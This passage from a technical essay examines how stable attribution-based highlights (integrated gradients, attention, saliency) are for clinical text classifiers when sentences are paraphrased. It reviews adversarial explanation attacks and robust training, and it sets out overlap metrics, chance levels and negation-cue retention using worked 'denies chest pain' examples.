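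The highlights depend on how the display treats the signs. A plain-gradient display colours only "denies" in the original and only "no" in the paraphrase. With integrated gradients, a signed display marks "chest pain" as evidence for "present" and the cue as evidence against it. Explaining the predicted label "absent" instead, with the score $1-F$, reverses the signs, so a display limited to supporting words would show only the cue. A display of absolute values gives the finding and the cue the same colour and intensity. With $k=1$ they would tie, and in a real network a tiny difference would decide which one appears. None of these displays highlights "patient".

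Integrated gradients are less steady when each word is a separate input. Suppose the classifier detects the finding only when "chest" and "pain" are both present, and detects the negation in the paraphrase only when "has" and "no" are both present. The score is then $cq(1-d)$ for the original and $cq(1-hn)$ for the paraphrase, where $c$, $q$, $d$, $h$ and $n$ are the inputs for "chest", "pain", "denies", "has" and "no".

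| Word | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| chest | +1/6 | +1/4 |
| pain | +1/6 | +1/4 |
| denies | **−1/3** | – |
| has | – | −1/4 |
| no | – | −1/4 |
| patient | 0 | 0 |

When the highlights show absolute scores, "denies" has clearly the highest score in the original, while four words tie in the paraphrase. The classifier applies the same rule to both sentences. The scores differ because integrated gradients divides a joint effect among the words that produce it, and the paraphrase needs one more word to produce it.

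### A firm negation can flatten the gradient

In a real network, the gradient can also move to "patient" when the output has levelled off. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates levelling off with the smooth activation $\log(1+e^{z})$, which is almost flat when $z$ is strongly negative.

Suppose a classifier uses such a unit, with invented weights, to detect an asserted finding. The finding adds 8 to $z$, "denies" subtracts 4, "no" subtracts 8, and a constant subtracts 5. The word "patient" adds 0.1 directly to the output, and the classifier answers "present" if the total exceeds 1. "The patient has chest pain" scores 3.15, so the classifier answers "present". The original sentence scores 0.41 and the paraphrase 0.11, so it answers "absent" for both.

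| Scoring method | Sentence | chest pain | cue | patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Original | **2.15** | −1.08 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | Paraphrase | 0.05 | −0.05 | **0.10** |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | Original | **0.61** | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | Paraphrase | 0.05 | −0.05 | **0.10** |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with the finding but no cue | Original | 0 | **−2.74** | 0.10 |
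| Integrated gradients, baseline with the finding but no cue | Paraphrase | 0 | **−3.04** | 0.10 |

In the paraphrase, gradient times input ranks "patient" first, even though "no" lowers the score by 3.04 and "patient" raises it by only 0.1. This unit responds more strongly to "no" than to "denies", so "no" pushes $z$ to −5 instead of −1. The slope at −5 is about 40 times smaller, so "no" gets a smaller attribution than "denies" even though it is the stronger negation.

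Integrated gradients also fails here from an empty baseline, although it was designed to deal with levelling-off. The straight path raises the finding and the cue together, so their effects on $z$ cancel and $z$ stays at −5 at every step. The path never passes through a sentence that mentions chest pain without negating it. With a baseline that contains the finding, the path starts from such a sentence, and the method ranks the cue first in both sentences. Pramanik and colleagues note more generally that integrated gradients depends heavily on the choice of baseline and path.

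Flattening in the final step does less harm because it doesn't change how the words rank. In a two-label classifier, turning the score into a probability $\pi$ multiplies every word's gradient by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is about 0.029 at a probability of 0.97 and 0.003 at 0.997. A display with a fixed colour threshold could still go blank for the more confident prediction.

Curvature is the rate at which the slopes themselves change. If a rewording shifts the input by a small amount $\delta$, then

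$$\nabla F(x+\delta)\approx\nabla F(x)+H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. In the two-input negation model, the entry of $H$ that links the finding and the cue is −1. If the network registers "no" at 0.8 instead of 1, the slope for the finding rises from 0 to 0.2, and integrated gradients changes from ½ and −½ to 0.6 and −0.4. The finding now outranks the cue in an absolute display because the network read the cue slightly less strongly.

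*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects input curvature to the fragility of gradient-based attributions. For vision transformers with softmax attention, it finds that the robustness of attention-based attributions depends instead on attention entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its weights. If the same holds for text, a classifier could have steady attention but unsteady gradients, or the reverse.

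### Baselines, sentence length and word pieces

Integrated gradients needs a baseline for each of the two sentences, and those baselines may not be equivalent. With padding tokens, the original has a six-token baseline and the paraphrase an eight-token one. If the classifier gives "absent" a probability of 0.60 for six padding tokens, 0.70 for eight, and 0.97 for both real sentences, the word scores sum to 0.37 in the original and 0.27 in the paraphrase. Part of the difference between the two highlights then comes from the padding, and printing the baseline predictions would reveal this.

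The path from the baseline to the sentence raises a similar problem. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a discretized variant of the method that follows a bent path, on the grounds that points on a straight line between word vectors don't represent real text. A classifier has never trained on such points, so its gradients there can be erratic, and the paths for two paraphrases pass through different points.

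A paraphrase can also change the highlights by replacing a single-token word with one that the tokenizer splits into pieces. If the two pieces score +0.30 and −0.25, the word scores 0.05 when the display adds the signed values and 0.55 when it adds the absolute values. Adding signed values can hide an influential word, while adding absolute values can exaggerate a weak one. Neither method solves the problem of scoring expressions longer than a word. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of "admit for observation", where token-level attribution emphasised isolated words and missed the phrase. "Has no" and "is free of" could be missed in the same way.

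### Attacks that move the highlights but not the label

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for rewordings that change an explanation. They used five general datasets of news and reviews and six kinds of network, including BERT. They explained the predictions with attention weights, integrated gradients and saliency maps (the absolute values of plain gradients). Their attack skips stopwords and tries replacing other words one for one with near-synonyms of the same part of speech. It keeps a substitute if the explanation moves further from the original and the predicted label stays the same. It could replace up to 40% of a text.

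They measured the correlation between the word scores before and after the attack, and counted how many of the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words stayed in those groups. On every dataset, model and attribution method, the attack lowered the correlation much more than random synonyms did. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation for integrated gradients to below 0.2, while the model's confidence that the review was positive stayed at 0.99.

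Which synonym a writer uses seems to matter more than which word gets replaced. Replacing randomly chosen words with carefully chosen synonyms worked almost as well as the full attack. When the words were chosen carefully but the synonyms were random, the attack worked little better than chance.

The gradient methods were not noticeably more stable in any one architecture than in the others. The transformers' self-attention seemed more robust than the other networks' explanations, but within BERT, attention weights changed more in later layers than in earlier ones. This is a problem for clinical displays, which usually show the last layer.

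Some substitutions in these experiments changed the meaning. In a news item about a US military base in Romania, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The label "world news" remained correct, but a good explanation can reasonably change when the text names a different person. Ivankay and colleagues measured the similarity between original and altered texts with a general sentence encoder. The scores mostly stayed above 0.7, which is still low enough to allow such changes.

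### The same weakness in medical text

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) extended the attack to three biomedical datasets: Hallmarks of Cancer (1,852 research abstracts), Drug Reviews (215,063 patient reviews) and MIMIC-III (intensive-care discharge summaries averaging about 2,500 words). A language model suited to each kind of text proposes the substitutes, which must not change the predicted label, or any of the predicted labels if a text has several.

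The four attribution methods tested include DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the word scores before and after the attack, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. "Adversarial" and "FAR" are two ways of training a more robust model.

| Dataset | Training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention |
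|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Ordinary | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer | FAR | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drug Reviews | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug Reviews | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug Reviews | FAR | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-III | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
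| MIMIC-III | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

With ordinary training, attention was more stable than integrated gradients on all three datasets. On the discharge summaries, which most resemble the chest-pain sentences, the similarity for integrated gradients averaged zero. The standard deviation was 0.37, so the pattern stayed much the same for some notes and partly reversed for others.

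The comparison probably makes attention look more stable than it is. Attention weights are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't fall below zero, whereas integrated gradients scores can have either sign. Including special tokens in the calculation can raise attention's similarity further. If a head gives a special token 80% of its weight in both texts and moves the other 20% from "denies" to "patient", the cosine similarity is still 0.94, even though the highlighted word has changed. Saliency has the same advantage if it drops the signs, as in the 2022 study, which may help explain its high values on two datasets. But it fell to 0.35 on the discharge summaries, so dropping the signs isn't the whole explanation.

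The examples in *DARE* also raise doubts about whether the altered text keeps its meaning. In a review of the antidepressant Zoloft, replacing "happier" with "anything" in "I didn't feel much better or happier" lowered the similarity between the ordinary model's original and new highlights to −0.32, while its confidence stayed the same. Against the FAR-trained model, the attack changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction". A similarity model built for medical text gave the original and altered reviews a similarity score of 0.93, yet a clinician would record two different side effects.

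### Training a model for steadier highlights

Adversarial training, the simpler of the two remedies, also trains the classifier on altered texts chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to label them correctly. The wording then has less effect on the output, which also tends to smooth the gradients. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.46 on Hallmarks of Cancer, but only from 0.48 to 0.49 on Drug Reviews, and it did not raise it on MIMIC-III.

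FAR, a framework for robust attributions that Ivankay and colleagues adapted from images, includes the explanation in the training objective. For each text $s$, the attack finds an altered version $\tilde{s}$, and the model learns to minimise

$$(1-\delta)\,L(\tilde{s})+\delta\,d\big[A(\tilde{s}),A(s)\big]$$

where $L$ is the classification error, $A$ gives the word scores, $d$ is the distance between two sets of scores, and $\delta$ sets how much the explanation counts. On Hallmarks of Cancer, FAR brought the similarity for integrated gradients to 0.65, and on Drug Reviews to 0.86. The training used only integrated gradients, but attention improved as well, reaching 0.86 on both datasets. There is no FAR result for MIMIC-III.

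*DARE* also reports a robustness constant, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the text. A lower constant means a more stable explanation. Compared with ordinary training, FAR reduced it by 38% to 76%, depending on the dataset and attribution method.

I would read these gains cautiously for two reasons.

FAR uses the same attack for training and evaluation, and Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could still succeed. Its objective also rewards stable highlights, whether or not they reflect what the model uses. A network could lower $d$ by concentrating its scores on a word that the attack never replaces.

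### A worst case is not a typical paraphrase

These attacks search for the most damaging rewording, so their results don't estimate what happens when another doctor writes the same finding. Suppose a single substitution leaves the top word unchanged 95% of the time. A search that tries 15 substitutes for each of 10 words makes 150 attempts and, if these were independent, would find at least one change 99.95% of the time. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports only a slight drop in its stability score for BERT under ordinary paraphrase, from 0.1097 to 0.0945 on one test set.

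The attacks also leave out many of the changes a paraphrase can make. One-for-one substitution can't turn the four words of "Patient denies chest pain" into the six of "The patient has no chest pain". An attack that skips stopwords would also never replace "no" if its stopword list includes it. Ordinary paraphrases may therefore disrupt the highlights in ways the attacks can't, though they may be milder because they aren't designed to disrupt them.

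The model's output can also change while the label stays the same. In the example with the flattened unit, both sentences are labelled "absent", but their output scores are 0.41 and 0.11. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual notion of robustness largely ignores such changes, and they call for a metric that exposes weaknesses of the attribution method rather than of the network. One measure in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) accounts for changes in output by dividing the relative change in the word scores by the relative change in the output, though it still takes the worst case among neighbouring inputs with the same prediction.

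### Models that select their own rationale

In an extractive rationale model, one part of the network selects the words to highlight, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. If the selection moves from "denies" to "patient", the evidence available to the second part has changed, whereas a similar shift in an attention or gradient display doesn't necessarily reflect such a change.

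Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, attacked five such models on five datasets by inserting groups of unrelated tokens. They treated predictions as broadly consistent if accuracy changed by no more than 5%. The models tended to select more meaningless tokens under attack. For one model on beer reviews, the selection shifted towards punctuation and other empty tokens in 57.0% of the affected samples.

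Neither a stronger encoder nor training on rationales marked by people prevented this. Adversarial training aimed at the predictions didn't help significantly either, whereas in *DARE* it helped integrated gradients considerably on one dataset. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, since Zhang and colleagues inserted up to 25 nonsense tokens, which is not clinical paraphrasing. Their result still shows that building rationale selection into the model is not enough to make the selection stable.

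### Stability depends on the model and the method

A model that looks stable under one attribution method can look less stable under another. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the regions highlighted at epochs 8 and 19 of training. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. They measured overlap with the pixel-level Jaccard index, which divides the area two highlights share by the total area they cover.

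| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients, but LayerCAM weights each location separately while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps. Switching between them reversed the order of the top two networks, but ResNet50V2 came last both times. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability must specify the attribution method or be based on several.

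That conclusion also applies to text because it concerns what a stability score measures. The ranking of the three networks doesn't apply, because both methods depend on the feature maps of convolutional networks and the experiment changed the model's training while keeping the image fixed, whereas paraphrasing changes the input to a fixed model.

The figures in *DARE* show a similar reversal for text. The ordinary Hallmarks of Cancer model was steadier than the MIMIC-III model under saliency (0.67 against 0.35) but slightly less steady under attention (0.66 against 0.70). This is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same inputs, because the attention gap is small compared with the spread between texts and the two models process different kinds of document.

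### Attention and gradients on the same text

Recent comparisons on text mostly measure which method finds the more relevant words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that gradient-based methods did better than pure attention on text classification, but worse than SHAP, which estimates each word's average effect across many combinations of words. A method that finds more relevant words isn't necessarily more stable. In *DARE*, for models with ordinary training, attention was more stable under attack than integrated gradients, but not consistently more stable than saliency, another gradient method.

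Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a passage that answers a question, then subtracted each method's score for the story from its score for the answer. Across four language models, the difference ranged from −0.41 to −0.28 for integrated gradients and from −0.52 to −0.39 for attention rollout, which combines attention across layers. Integrated gradients did slightly better on each model, but both methods scored the story higher than the answer. The paper describes scores that sum to one over the paragraph, yet reports values as high as 5.10 for its own method, so the size of these gaps is hard to interpret.

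*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from gradient times input with those from attention weights multiplied by their own gradients. With the same text and model, the two methods shared about nine of their 20 tokens on average (Jaccard overlap 0.30, range 0.12 to 0.47). The average is rough because it comes from only five abstracts, one per category. A comparison that used attention for one wording and gradients for the other could therefore show a large shift that the paraphrase did not cause.

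## How to compute and read rationale overlap

In the earlier example of a shift, one attention head gave its two largest weights to "denies" and "chest" in "Patient denies chest pain", and to "patient" and "chest" in "The patient has no chest pain". With $k=2$, the top-k sets are {denies, chest} and {patient, chest}. Jaccard overlap divides the number of words two sets share by the number of distinct words in both together:

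$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The sets share "chest" and contain three distinct words, so the score is 1/3.

Suppose instead that the head had stayed on the negation, with weights in the paraphrase of 0.40 for "no", 0.20 for "chest", 0.16 for "pain", 0.12 for "patient", 0.07 for "has" and 0.05 for "the". The top-2 set would be {no, chest}, which also scores 1/3 because it shares only "chest" with {denies, chest}. A clinician would see that the negation is missing from {patient, chest} and only reworded in {no, chest}, but raw Jaccard overlap doesn't distinguish the two.

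Concept-aligned overlap can distinguish a rationale that has only been reworded from one that has moved to a different concept. If the original rationale is {denies, chest} and the program treats "denies" and "no" as the same item before it counts, {no, chest} scores 1 instead of 1/3, while {patient, chest} still scores 1/3.

### What each measure leaves out

Top-k intersection is the number of shared words divided by $k$. Token F1, which combines precision and recall as in the search for negation heads, works out for two sets as

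$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

When both sets have $k$ words, token F1 equals top-k intersection, and $J=F_1/(2-F_1)$. All three measures then give the same ordering of pairs by overlap, so reporting one is enough. Jaccard is on a different scale from the other two, and a value of 0.5 means that the sets share two thirds of their words. None of the measures accounts for the order of the words within a set or the size of their scores.

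Span-matching F1 applies the same formula to whole highlighted phrases. Two phrases match only if they contain the same words in the same order, so "chest pain" against "pain" scores 0. An exact version also requires the phrases to be in the same place, which makes sense for two highlights of one document but not for a paraphrase that moves the words. A position-independent version compares only the wording.

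Rank correlation uses the order of the words. Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's ranks in the two lists and $n$ is the number of words. It needs the same words in both lists, so a program has to restrict it to the shared ones, here "patient", "chest" and "pain". That removes the negation cue from the calculation.

Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

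$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A word missing from one sentence gets a score of 0 there. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale, so halving every score in one sentence doesn't change it.

Rank-biased overlap takes both set overlap and rank order into account. It computes the top-k intersection at depths 1, 2 and so on, then averages the results with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step, so the top of the list counts most. The table shows all these measures for the two possible outcomes for the chest-pain pair.

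| Measure | Cue lost, raw | Cue kept, raw | Cue lost, aligned | Cue kept, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap, top 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Token F1 and top-k intersection, top 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Span-matching F1, position-independent, top 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$, depth 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, shared words | −0.50 | 1 | −0.80 | 1 |
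| Cosine similarity, all words | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Without alignment, cosine similarity ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. "Patient" occurs in both sentences, so extra weight on it raises the score, while weight on "no" adds nothing to the dot product because the word is absent from the original. Spearman correlation separates the outcomes, but only because "patient" changed rank. If "no" had ranked last in the paraphrase while "chest", "pain" and "patient" kept their order, the raw correlation would still be 1 even though the rationale had lost the negation.

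The choice of measure can determine whether a method looks stable. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) studied explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. In one description of heartburn and choking, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The explanations before and after these changes scored 0.90 on a Jaccard overlap that weights words by importance, 0.72 on ordinary Jaccard overlap, 0.50 on Spearman's footrule (which adds up how many places each word moved) and 0.10 on a measure they call Kendall's tau.

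The lowest figure is low largely because of the formula. Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of items whose order has reversed, but the formula Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. One new word at the top of a list can therefore push every other word out of place and bring the score to zero. They conclude that some measures are too sensitive and produce wrong estimates of stability. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers rank-biased overlap for a similar reason. In its simulation with 50,000 reorderings of 50 features, rank-biased overlap gave finely graded scores, while other measures returned zero for more than half of the reorderings. That is an advantage for long ranked lists, but in the chest-pain pair rank-biased overlap does no better than Jaccard until someone matches the cues.

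### Chance level and ceiling

Two highlights can overlap by luck, especially in short sentences. If a program picked two words at random from each chest-pain sentence, it could choose 6 pairs from the original and 15 from the paraphrase, which makes 90 combinations. In 3 of them the pairs are identical and score 1, and in 39 they share one word and score 1/3. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore

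$$\frac{3\times 1+39\times\tfrac13}{90}\approx 0.18$$

A score of 1/3 is nearly twice the chance level, but 47% of random combinations score at least that high, so a single short sentence can't show that a rationale is stable. An average over many pairs can show stability if it is clearly above the average chance level for the same pairs.

Changed vocabulary also puts a ceiling on the score. "Denies" doesn't occur in the paraphrase, so no highlight of the paraphrase can match it. If $m$ of the $k$ highlighted words are missing from the other sentence, raw Jaccard overlap can't exceed

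$$\frac{k-m}{k+m}$$

For {denies, chest}, the ceiling is 1/3. Both outcomes in the example reach it, including the one that lost the negation. Dividing each score by its ceiling would therefore give both a 1, so this correction can't replace alignment.

Chance level and ceiling both depend on $k$, as the chest-pain pair shows.

| k | Expected overlap of random highlights | Highest possible raw overlap if "denies" is highlighted |
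|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

With $k=4$, the highlight covers the whole original sentence, so the score no longer measures what the method selected there. Taking a fixed percentage of the words causes a different problem. Half of the original is two words and half of the paraphrase is three, so the score can't exceed 2/3 even when both highlighted words from the original match.

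Chance produces much less overlap in long texts. For two random sets of $k$ words from the same $n$ words, the expected overlap is roughly $k/(2n-k)$. With $k=15$, that is 0.33 for a text of 30 words and 0.03 for a text of 300. Averages from datasets with different text lengths are therefore comparable only if each is reported with its own chance level.

In a long text, though, a high overlap score can hide a shift in the rationale. If a note has 15 highlighted words and, after one sentence is paraphrased, "patient" is highlighted instead of that sentence's negation cue, the overlap is still 14/16, or 0.88. Calculating overlap for the reworded sentence alone makes the loss visible.

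Some methods give different rationales even when the text is not paraphrased. LIME uses random sampling, and Burger and colleagues note that its explanations of the same document can differ substantially between runs. Running such a method twice on the original text shows the highest overlap to expect after a paraphrase.

### Matching words with the same meaning

The simplest form of alignment replaces each word with a concept label before counting. "Denies" and "no" both become "negation", and the usual formulas apply. A graded form gives partial credit for imperfect synonyms. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, pairs each word $a$ in the original explanation with its counterpart $M(a)$ in the new one and adds up their similarities:

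$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\text{Syn}(a,M(a))}{|A\cup B|-m}$$

Here $\text{Syn}$ ranges from 0 to 1, identical words score 1, and $m$ is the number of matched pairs of different words. Subtracting $m$ from the size of the union counts each of these pairs once instead of twice. For example, if "denies" and "no" get full credit as a match, the numerator for {denies, chest} and {no, chest} is 2. The union has 3 words, so the score is 1 with the subtraction and 2/3 without it.

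Burger gives a medical example in which a patient reports feeling "really sick", having a rash all over and being "worried". The altered text uses "real sickly" and "alarmed" instead. The two explanations each list seven words and share four, so the raw score is 4/10. The weighted score is 0.64, which fits the formula without the subtraction if the three replaced words have an average similarity of 0.8. With the subtraction, the score would be about 0.91. Two groups could therefore use the same synonyms, both call the result weighted Jaccard overlap, and report scores more than 0.25 apart.

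Burger applies similar weights to the ranked measures, and *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) applies them to Spearman's footrule by dividing the change in rank between two matched words by their similarity. A weaker match therefore makes the same change in rank count for more. But if the two words have the same rank, the distance is zero no matter how poorly they match.

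The attacks in these experiments replaced one word with one other word, so it was already clear which words corresponded. An ordinary paraphrase doesn't come with a list of replacements. "The patient has no chest pain" adds "the" and "has", and "Patient is free of chest pain" expresses the cue in three words. Someone has to decide which words correspond, and the several aids for doing this all have faults.

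General synonym tables such as WordNet list words that can replace each other, so they only match words of the same part of speech. They would match "pain" with "ache" but not the verb "denies" with the determiner "no". Word embeddings, which represent words by the contexts they appear in, can compare any two words, but they measure relatedness rather than sameness of meaning. Burger points out that "good" and "frog" will probably score as somewhat similar, and that many embeddings give one vector to all senses of a word. Opposites are a greater problem for negation. "Patient denies" and "Patient reports" occur in almost identical contexts, so an embedding may well treat the two verbs as near-synonyms and credit a reversed meaning. Burger suggests a scale from −1 to 1 with opposites at −1, which would penalise this error only if the similarity function recognised opposites.

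For findings, medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical concepts, let a program match "T2DM" with "type 2 diabetes". But fine distinctions between concepts can cause false mismatches. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) compared SNOMED-based matches with diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In one record, the mapping gave every mention of "fall" the code for repeated falls, but the record had the code for a fall from slipping or tripping. Comparing only the codes would count a correct highlight as a miss.

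Trigger lists cover the negation cues, as in older tools such as NegEx and ConText. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) uses 122 trigger patterns to sort each mention of a condition into one of seven classes: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history and historical. The extra classes matter because similar phrases can belong to different ones. "Pneumonia ruled out" means that the patient doesn't have it, while "rule out pneumonia" means that someone still has to check. A list that strips word endings would match the two and hide a change of meaning. The *ClinicalBench* patterns also account for scope, meaning which words a cue applies to. In "No change in medication, chest pain persists", "no" applies to "change in medication", so a highlight on it doesn't count as highlighting a negation of chest pain.

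Even a correct match can discard information. "Denies" records what the patient said, while "no" may record what the doctor concluded. The matching table therefore has to suit the label. It can treat the two words as equivalent for a classifier that only decides whether chest pain is present, but not for one that detects disagreement between patients and doctors.

Alignment also raises the chance level, since more words can now match. For random top-2 sets from the chest-pain pair, matching the cues raises the expected overlap from 0.18 to 0.24. A table that accepts many matches can raise it much further, so developers should fix the table before they look at any highlights, and have a clinician check a sample of its matches. Stinard's audit of his own benchmark shows why these precautions matter, as it found 56% of the automatically generated reference answers defective. He doesn't report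 how many of those errors came from the trigger patterns.

### Pairs with a prediction flip

If the classifier answers "absent" for the original and "present" for the paraphrase, the two rationales explain different answers and ought to differ. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore computes stability only for pairs with the same predicted class, and reports the share of pairs that remain. The paper studies images, but the argument also applies to text, as invented figures for two text classifiers illustrate.

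| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same prediction | 95 | 70 |
| Their average overlap | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| Pairs with a flip | 5 | 30 |
| Their average overlap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average over all 100 pairs | **0.49** | 0.45 |

Classifier A wins on the pooled average only because it flips less often. When the prediction holds, classifier B's rationales are the steadier ones.

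Leaving out the flips without saying so would be worse than pooling. A clinical paraphrase keeps the correct label, so every flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a classifier that flips on 30 pairs in 100 has a bigger problem than its highlights. The remaining pairs are also likely to be easier. In the image experiments, the average share of pairs that remained was 0.1% when the image moved sideways by 20 pixels and 34.5% when noise was added. These figures need some caution, because the paper also reports an average of 63.3% for one dataset across all five types of change, while the highest rates it lists for the individual types would allow at most 41%.

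The classifier's output can change even when the predicted label stays the same, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also mention a stricter filter that limits the change in confidence, but they didn't test it. Researchers running a text experiment can easily report the average change in probability alongside the overlap. They should also separate the unflipped pairs that the classifier got right both times from those it got wrong both times, since a stable rationale isn't a merit when the prediction is wrong.

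### A separate score for the negation cue

Overlap scores weight all words equally, so a highlight that loses the most important word, the cue, can score higher than one that keeps it. Suppose the original highlight has five words. If one paraphrase's highlight keeps four of them but replaces the cue with "patient", its aligned Jaccard overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If another's keeps the cue but replaces two generic words with two others, its overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

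Cue retention measures this directly:

$$R=\frac{\text{unflipped pairs with the cue highlighted in both sentences}}{\text{unflipped pairs with the cue highlighted in the original}}$$

The cue counts as highlighted in the paraphrase if any equivalent cue for the same finding is in the top-k set. If "denies" is highlighted in 100 originals and an equivalent cue is highlighted in 60 of their paraphrases, $R$ is 0.60. Two words chosen at random from "The patient has no chest pain" include "no" a third of the time, so 0.60 would be well above chance but far from reliable.

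Cues of several words need a rule, fixed in advance, for when they count as highlighted. Counting "free of" as highlighted when only "of" is in the top-k set would be too lenient, and requiring every word would make long cues look unstable. Requiring the word that carries the negation, here "free", seems a fair compromise.

Retention has the same cut-off problem as any top-k score, so it helps to report the cue's change in rank and weight as well. In the outcome that lost the cue, its rank fell from first to fourth and its weight from 0.45 to 0.14. With $k=2$, a fall from second to third place would count as the same loss but be much less concerning. Running the calculation from the paraphrase back to the original also shows whether the classifier gains cues as often as it loses them. If it does, the highlights are noisy, but if the losses are mostly in one direction, some wordings push the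 negation cue out of the top k.

### Overlap with what people highlight

The same formulas can measure plausibility, which is how closely a model's rationale matches the words an expert marked, but plausibility scores can miss a loss of stability. Suppose a clinician marks {denies, chest, pain} in the original and {no, chest, pain} in the paraphrase, and the model highlights {denies, chest} and then {chest, pain}. Each highlight has an overlap of 2/3 with the clinician's, although the second omits the negation. If a model instead highlights {patient, chest} both times, its two highlights overlap perfectly, but each has an overlap of only 1/4 with the clinician's.

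Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, compared a model's attention with human rationales on 2,446 cancer pathology reports in which specialists had marked the text that showed where the cancer began. The model's task was to identify that site, and it was a transformer for long clinical texts with an added attention layer. The researchers averaged the attention scores of word pieces to get one score per word, selected the words above the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles, and calculated the proportion that lay within the specialists' rationales.

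The thresholds limit how high that proportion can be. An average test report has about 549 words and a rationale about 13. The 90th percentile selects about 55 words, so even if these included the whole rationale, the proportion would be only about 23%. The limit is about 46% at the 95th percentile, and the proportion could approach 100% only at the 98th, which selects 11 words. Random highlighting would give about 4% at every threshold. These are rough values based on average lengths, but they show that a low proportion at the 90th percentile doesn't necessarily mean a poor rationale.

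The annotations also add some uncertainty. Preprocessing had lost the positions of the marked passages, so Metzner and colleagues counted every occurrence of a marked phrase in a report as marked, including any that the specialist had not marked. The specialists marked text only where they disagreed with an automatic system's answer, so the reports are probably harder than average.

Metzner and colleagues tested whether training on human rationales brings a model's attention closer to them. Adding about 97,000 rationales to the 87,000 training reports gave the highest overlap of the versions they tried. Adding the same number of extra reports instead gave about the same overlap for word-level attention, but less for attention to phrases. Training on rationales alone gave the lowest overlap. Accuracy rose from 0.900 to 0.908 with the extra reports and to 0.904 with the added rationales.

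Another version of the model, trained on reports with the specialists' rationales removed, reached the same accuracy (0.900) as the model trained on full reports, and its rationales overlapped with the specialists' to a similar degree. A model could evidently learn the answer from words other than those experts consider decisive, so low overlap with experts is weak evidence that a rationale misrepresents the model.

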